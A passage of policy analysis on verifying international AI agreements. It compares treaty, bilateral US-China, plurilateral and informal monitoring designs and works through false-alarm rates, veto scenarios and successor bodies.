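Rare violations create a further problem that careful handling of evidence does not solve. Suppose a monitor watches 500 declared sites, one of which is breaking the rules. The monitor's test catches 90 per cent of violating sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant ones.

- Correct flags: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- False flags: 499 × 0.02 ≈ 10
- Chance that a flagged site is the violator: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8 per cent

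Even with a test that sounds accurate, about eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong, because compliant sites outnumber the violator 499 to one. If the monitor ran the test every month, it would get about 120 false alarms a year.

Now suppose it applies a second test with the same error rates to the flagged sites, and the two tests are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to err where the first did.

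- Correct double flags: 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81
- False double flags: 10 × 0.02 = 0.2
- Chance that a double-flagged site is the violator: 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.2) ≈ 80 per cent

The cost is that the monitor now misses the violator 19 per cent of the time instead of 10.

The findings' weight depends on how independent the tests are. A power sensor and a network sensor might both react to the same unusual but legal job, such as a large scientific simulation. The second test would then repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

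| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | False double flags | Chance that a double-flagged site is the violator |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.2 | 80% |
| 10% | 1 | 45% |
| 50% | 5 | 14% |
| 100% (the same test again) | 10 | 8% |

The first three rows assume that the second test still catches nine violators in ten. Most of the drop comes from a small overlap in false alarms. If the second test repeats one in ten of the first test's false alarms, the figure falls below half. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent", but no one has measured how often the layers would be wrong about the same site, and pilots on a single rack of chips cannot show it. Finding out would take trials at many honest data centres that deliberately run unusual jobs.

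Good intelligence can raise confidence in a finding as much as a second test. If it correctly narrowed the search to ten sites, the first test would wrongly flag only about 0.2 honest sites on average, and a flag from that test alone would be right about 83 per cent of the time. But outsiders who cannot see the intelligence cannot check that figure. To them, the flagged site is still one of 500, and the finding looks only 8 per cent likely to be right.

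An 8 per cent chance that a flagged site is in breach justifies asking questions but not punishing anyone. If a bank dropped every flagged company, nearly all the companies it dropped would be honest. Inspecting all eleven or so flagged sites would find the violator nine times in ten, as long as the inspectors could get in and recognise a breach.

### Authority and checkability

A UN mandate gives a finding authority, which is a reason to accept it without redoing the work. The mandate also has legal effects in some countries, where the government can freeze assets only if the UN has listed their owner. A finding is checkable if a sceptic can redo the work, and it can have authority without being checkable, or the reverse. Kadi's UN listing had authority but came with no evidence that European judges could check. The seismic data behind the American accusation against China were open to other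 governments but came with no verdict.

Even a finding from an authoritative body can be rejected. The UN's highest court issued the Rohingya judgment, and Myanmar's government called it unfair and a "great disappointment" the next day (AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026)). Russia and China would not accept a finding about themselves just because its evidence was sound, either. The findings would matter most to readers who have not made up their minds. For banks, cloud providers and EU courts, checkable evidence could replace much of what a UN mandate offers. It would be less useful to governments that need a UN decision before they can act.

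Publishing evidence for governments to check would be less useful to those without experts. Few countries could rerun a sample of a training run or analyse raw network traffic. The rest would have to ask someone they trusted, so the findings would again depend on the authority of whoever vouched for them. A monitor could help by paying several laboratories in different regions to repeat its analysis, including at least one chosen by its critics.

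Rechecking a monitor's findings cannot reveal what the monitor left out, such as its own members' data centres. Signed records also cannot settle whether a training run broke an ambiguous rule, which is a question for lawyers.

Above all, they cannot show whether an undeclared site exists. A hidden data centre would not be among the 500, so even a perfectly accurate test of those sites would miss it. To detect undeclared nuclear work, the IAEA compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and with outside information such as trade data, news reports and scientific papers. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a public database of similar material on AI, including patents, company announcements and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without any government's consent, and anyone could check the entries, though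 Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. A mismatch between the database and a state's declarations could identify a building worth visiting, but finding no mismatch would be only weak evidence that the state had no hidden sites.

If the government then refused a visit, the monitor still could not say what was inside. An agreement could make refusal a breach, as it is for challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. Or it could presume, as Baker and colleagues suggest, that a state which refuses has something to hide. That presumption would be risky if false alarms were common, since most refusals might then protect ordinary military or commercial secrets. A refusal would be much easier to prove than a hidden training run, because the monitor would need only its dated request and the government's answer.

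## Treaty, plurilateral and informal designs for AI compared

The institution behind the monitor determines who could make such a request and what would follow a refusal. Proposals for AI range from a permanent treaty agency to informal groups of scientists and testers. Most have not been put into practice, and the few bodies that already carry out checks have the weakest legal powers.

### Treaty designs

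An agency modeled on the IAEA would have its own treaty, its own inspectors and a board that decides by majority. Its supporters' best argument is that states would promise access before anyone accused them of anything, and that neither the promise nor the agency would expire. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), now mainly of historical interest, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

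*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more detailed. MIRI is a Californian organisation that fears superintelligence could lead to human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Running at full speed, 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations and about two years for 10^24, so training a banned model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be very slow.

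Members would register their larger clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate the monitoring. An Executive Council would oversee it, at first with only the United States and China as members, and either country could overrule the technical body. The draft calls this a veto, but it is separate from the Security Council veto, and Russia, Britain and France would not have it unless they joined the Executive Council.

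| Decision | Who takes it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run does not start |
| Approve a challenge inspection | Executive Council | No inspection |
| Appoint the director-general, for four years | Executive Council | No appointment |
| Adopt the budget | Executive Council | No budget |
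| Change a limit in an emergency | Director-general | The change lapses after 30 days |

Disagreement favours restraint only in the first row, and in most of the others it favours whichever government wants less monitoring. Scher and colleagues model their draft's challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the draft's general voting rule, however, the accused power could apparently stop an inspection of itself by withholding its agreement.

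The 30-day rule would also weaken the agreement over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year. If the two governments failed for two years to agree on a lower limit, a legal run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 when the agreement began. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which should slow this decline, but inspectors would find it harder to monitor research than to count chips.

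The best case for giving two countries so much control is that neither would join otherwise, and no AI agreement could work without them. A council of two can also change the rules faster than a conference of 190. Each power would also monitor the other by its own means, and the technical body would share what it learned about declared training runs with both. A deadlock would therefore leave the United States and China much better informed than the other members. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

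### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun with a much smaller idea, an alert system for AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls.

After a summit in Washington later that week, both sides announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would meet in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

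Supporters of this approach can argue that the two countries whose cooperation matters most are talking directly, and that no third country can stop them. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". On 10 November Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help prepare for a future monitor, which could not use a test that only one side accepted.

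The talks in Shenzhen on 19 November produced a political pledge but no monitoring. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He used both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which would be very different rules to check. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

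The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military pledge. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The accounts are compatible, but without a joint text each government can describe the agreement as it likes. Four days after the meeting, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a discussion of how the dialogue and the channel should proceed (*What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*).

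The AI talks also depend on the trade talks. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, although the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily stop too.

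### Plurilateral groups

Countries that agree with one another can move faster. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

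Companies signed the Paris Call themselves, which is its most promising feature. They hold most of the evidence a monitor would want, and they can start sharing it before their governments reach any agreement. But the Call's provision for testing applies "where appropriate", so each company decides when testing is needed.

China's own initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, dates from July 2026. China presents it as a forum for cooperation and for helping poorer countries use AI. It has no right to inspect anyone. In September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should have the central role in governing AI and that China would keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua.

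In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When asked about it, China's foreign ministry objected to drawing ideological lines in AI or forming closed, exclusive groups (China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). China would probably make the same objection to a US-led monitoring group.

An older proposal would have given such a group a way to pressure outsiders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. Member countries would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips. No such organisation exists. These trade restrictions would work well against a small country that wants to trade with the members,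 but much less well against the United States or China, because few members could afford to stop buying from either.

### Informal bodies, and what anyone verifies today

The UN's scientific panel on AI does not carry out inspections. The best argument for it is that governments may accept a common account of what AI can do even if they disagree about everything else.

National AI institutes come closer to verification. Ten members, including the United States and the European Union but not China, launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Some of the institutes test leading models, as do independent evaluators such as METR, a Californian non-profit. They can check a developer's claims about what a model does, and sometimes find problems the developer missed. Supporters can fairly say that this approach produces results now, while diplomats are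 still discussing treaties.

Among these bodies, only the testers verify anything today, and they usually need the developer's permission to examine anything beyond the public model. None of them counts a country's chips or looks for undeclared training runs. The incident channel could one day carry useful information, but each government would decide what to send.

### If a permanent member vetoes renewal

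A veto in the Security Council could not close any of these bodies, because the Council would not have created them. An IAEA-style agency would still report to its members and would lose only the chance of UN sanctions against a state that cheated. The Paris Call's signatories and the national institutes would keep the same information and modest influence over companies.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could have a similar effect without a Security Council veto. The two governments would have to agree on a director-general at least every four years, and if they did not, the post could stay empty, as the seats on the Iran panel did. Only Executive Council members pay for the regular budget, so one of them could also withhold a large part of the money. American and Chinese inspectors might keep visiting each other's sites for a while, and each government would keep what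 its own people had learned. The other members would have little information and no vote that could end the deadlock.

The bilateral dialogue has no mandate to renew, but each meeting requires both governments to attend, so either can end the dialogue by not agreeing on a date. Both would then stop getting information through it, but would keep the leverage that their trade gives them over each other.

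The veto is therefore the easiest of the threats to avoid, as long as the Security Council does not create the monitor.

### If the United States or China tells its companies to refuse access

A withdrawal does more damage, because it removes the evidence as well as the state's political support.

| Design | What keeps working | Who still gets information | Leverage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
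| IAEA-style agency | Inspections in other countries, reports on the refusal | All members, though mostly from old records | Members' own sanctions; refusal is a breach until withdrawal takes effect |
| MIRI draft | Monitoring of the remaining members | Mainly the other power, through its own intelligence | A chip embargo, and possibly sabotage or force |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing | Neither side | Trade and export controls |
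| Paris Call | Testing in the signatory countries | Signatories | Public criticism |
| 2023 certification plan | Audits of certified jurisdictions | Member states | Trade restrictions and a chip embargo |
| Scientific panel, institutes and evaluators | Research and tests of public models | Anyone who reads the results | Reputation |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but their signatures would not protect it, because the companies must follow American law. They might still publish their own test results if the US government allowed them to.

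Leaving has the harshest consequences under the MIRI draft. The state would become a non-member, and non-members may not own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The remaining power would have a register of the other's clusters no more than about 90 days old. It would also know where to strike, because the draft concentrates chips in a limited number of declared facilities. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because such sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Iranian officials drew the opposite conclusion from the attacks of 2025, and a government that feared an attack might never agree to concentrate its chips. The threat of a strike is also hard to believe when both countries have nuclear weapons.

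A chip embargo is more realistic, but its effect would depend on which country has left. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and most of the factories that make them are in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan would accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities. If China withdrew, the United States and its allies could cut off most of its supply of advanced foreign chips. If the United States withdrew, the others would have far less to withhold. China could respond by restricting rare earth exports, as it had the year before in answer to American tariffs, according to ABC News, but this would also hurt other countries.

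The United States has already used much of this leverage for another purpose. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. A government that already faces an embargo loses little by breaking an AI agreement, so the United States would have to sell China something it would not want to lose. The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing a "paucity of orders" as China builds up its own chip industry. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, access to better chips would still be a valuable reward, but less so as Chinese chips improve.

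### If one state's experts block a finding

In an IAEA-style agency, no government's expert has to approve a report. A hostile member can dispute a finding, but every other member can still use it when deciding on sanctions.

The MIRI draft is less clear about whether a member could block a finding. Each Executive Council member can overrule the technical body's decisions, so if publishing a finding counts as a decision, the United States or China could suppress one about itself. The effect would differ from that of the blocked findings on North Korea, because the rival government would often have the evidence already. American inspectors would be present when a large Chinese training run began, and Chinese inspectors when an American one did. The rival could respond with export controls or leave the agreement. Suppression would mainly keep the evidence from countries outside the Council.

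The bilateral dialogue produces no joint findings, so there are none for anyone to block. If one government thinks the other has hidden an incident, it can say so publicly, and other countries will have to decide which of them to believe.

Members of a plurilateral group might suppress findings to help an ally, for example by protecting its largest company. The Paris Call has no joint investigators, so the problem has not come up. A future version could let a majority of its experts publish findings with the dissent attached. The UN's scientific panel could do the same if experts from one country tried to weaken a conclusion. The panel's evidence also comes from published sources that other scientists can read.

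The company being evaluated is more likely than a government to block an independent evaluator, because it supplies the model and can make confidentiality a condition of access. If the company blocked a report, the evaluator could still test the public version of the model and refuse to endorse the company's claims. Customers and insurers might notice that refusal, but they could not learn what the evaluator had seen inside the company.

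### Include both powers, or start without one

These designs differ mainly in whether they include both the United States and China and accept that either can block decisions, or start without one of them and lose access to its data centres.

The case for including both the United States and China in an agreement to limit AI is very strong. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else was bound to, they thought the pause might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. These figures are uncertain and dated, but neither government would hold back for long if inspections covered only its own side.

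Independence is worth more if the aim is to inform everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inclusive monitor finds 80 per cent of violations because it can enter data centres, while an independent one finds 20 per cent from outside and publishes everything it finds. The inclusive monitor tells the public more only if more than a quarter of its findings survive the members' objections. If the two powers blocked nine findings in ten, the public would learn of only 8 per cent of violations. The UN panel on North Korea shows that a well-placed objector can have a large effect.

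The outside monitor's figure is likely to be lower for AI than it was for North Korea, because so much of the evidence is inside data centres.

A group's strength also depends on which country is missing. A group with the United States but not China would have access to most of the leading developers and a strong position in the chip trade. A group with neither, such as the Paris Call, relies on companies whose home governments have made no commitments. Starting without China might also make it harder to bring China in later, because the rules and equipment would look American. China's reaction to the nine-country supply-chain agreement suggests this.

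An agreement can accept some kinds of veto without accepting all of them. Nobody can stop the United States or China from refusing inspectors entry to its own sites, so any design has to allow for that. But it does not also have to let them suppress reports, keep posts empty or withhold approval for the next year's work. The most useful compromise would include both powers on equal terms and let each control entry to its own sites, while leaving inspectors free to report a refusal. Both powers would face more scrutiny than under the MIRI draft, and they might reject the compromise. In that case a limited bilateral deal would still be better than none, provided that its supporters did not present it as independent verification.

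Until both powers agree, other states could do the work that needs no access, such as testing public models, comparing chip sales with known data centres and training inspectors.

### A successor in waiting

Governments could also prepare for failure by combining designs, for example by attaching a standing plurilateral body to the treaty. If the treaty agency closed, or a major power shut it out for longer than an agreed period, the smaller body would take over whatever work remained possible. This would shorten a gap like the one between the closure of the North Korea panel and its replacement's first report.

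Having a successor ready could make a veto more likely. A hostile government could say that closing the UN body did no harm because another one was already at work, and the UN body's supporters might make fewer concessions to save it. But a government that wants to stop the reporting gains less from a veto if the reporting continues anyway.

A successor body makes a veto less useful by continuing some of the reporting, but it also reduces the blame for casting one. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the reporting the successor can preserve. Suppose a government values ending the reporting at 10 and expects 8 in harm from blame and lost goodwill. It gains 2, so it casts the veto. If a successor would preserve 60 per cent of the reporting and reduce the harm by 30 per cent, the veto would bring a benefit of only 4 and a harm of 5.6, so the government would lose 1.6 by casting it.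 If the successor could preserve only 10 per cent of the reporting but reduced the harm by the same 30 per cent, the benefit would be 9 and the government would gain 3.4, more than if there were no successor.

A sanctions monitor is closer to the 60 per cent case, because ships and bank transfers stay visible from outside. An AI monitor that loses access to data centres may be closer to the 10 per cent case, so the objection is more serious for AI than the North Korean experience suggests. But it is not decisive. Russia vetoed the JIM and the panels on Mali and North Korea when no replacement was waiting, so the lack of a replacement does not reliably deter a veto.

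Designers could discourage countries from triggering a successor body by attaching a penalty to its activation. Members might agree in advance that a country that closed the treaty body or expelled its inspectors would lose its licences to buy advanced chips, or its access to the shared sensor data. The penalty should apply without a new vote. It would be most credible if members were already selling chips to countries that complied, but it would have little effect on the United States, which could be the country that leaves.

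The treaty body's files are a harder problem. A successor would need the chip registers and earlier measurements to know what had changed. But China would have given its records to an agency it belonged to, not to a group led by its rivals. If the files passed automatically to that group, governments would tell the treaty body less from the beginning, but otherwise the successor would have almost nothing to compare new findings with. One compromise is to leave the confidential files with a neutral custodian, much as the IIIM keeps evidence on Syria. The successor could ask whether a particular new fact agrees with the files, and the custodian could answer just yes or no. The parties would have to write this into the treaty at the start, when they might still find it acceptable.

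The successor also needs work before the crisis so that its staff get practice. It could repeat some of the treaty body's analysis, test public models and track the chip trade. This work would serve as a second opinion for as long as the treaty body survived. If the treaty body collapsed, the successor could publish its first report within weeks, though the report would cover only what its members could see from outside.
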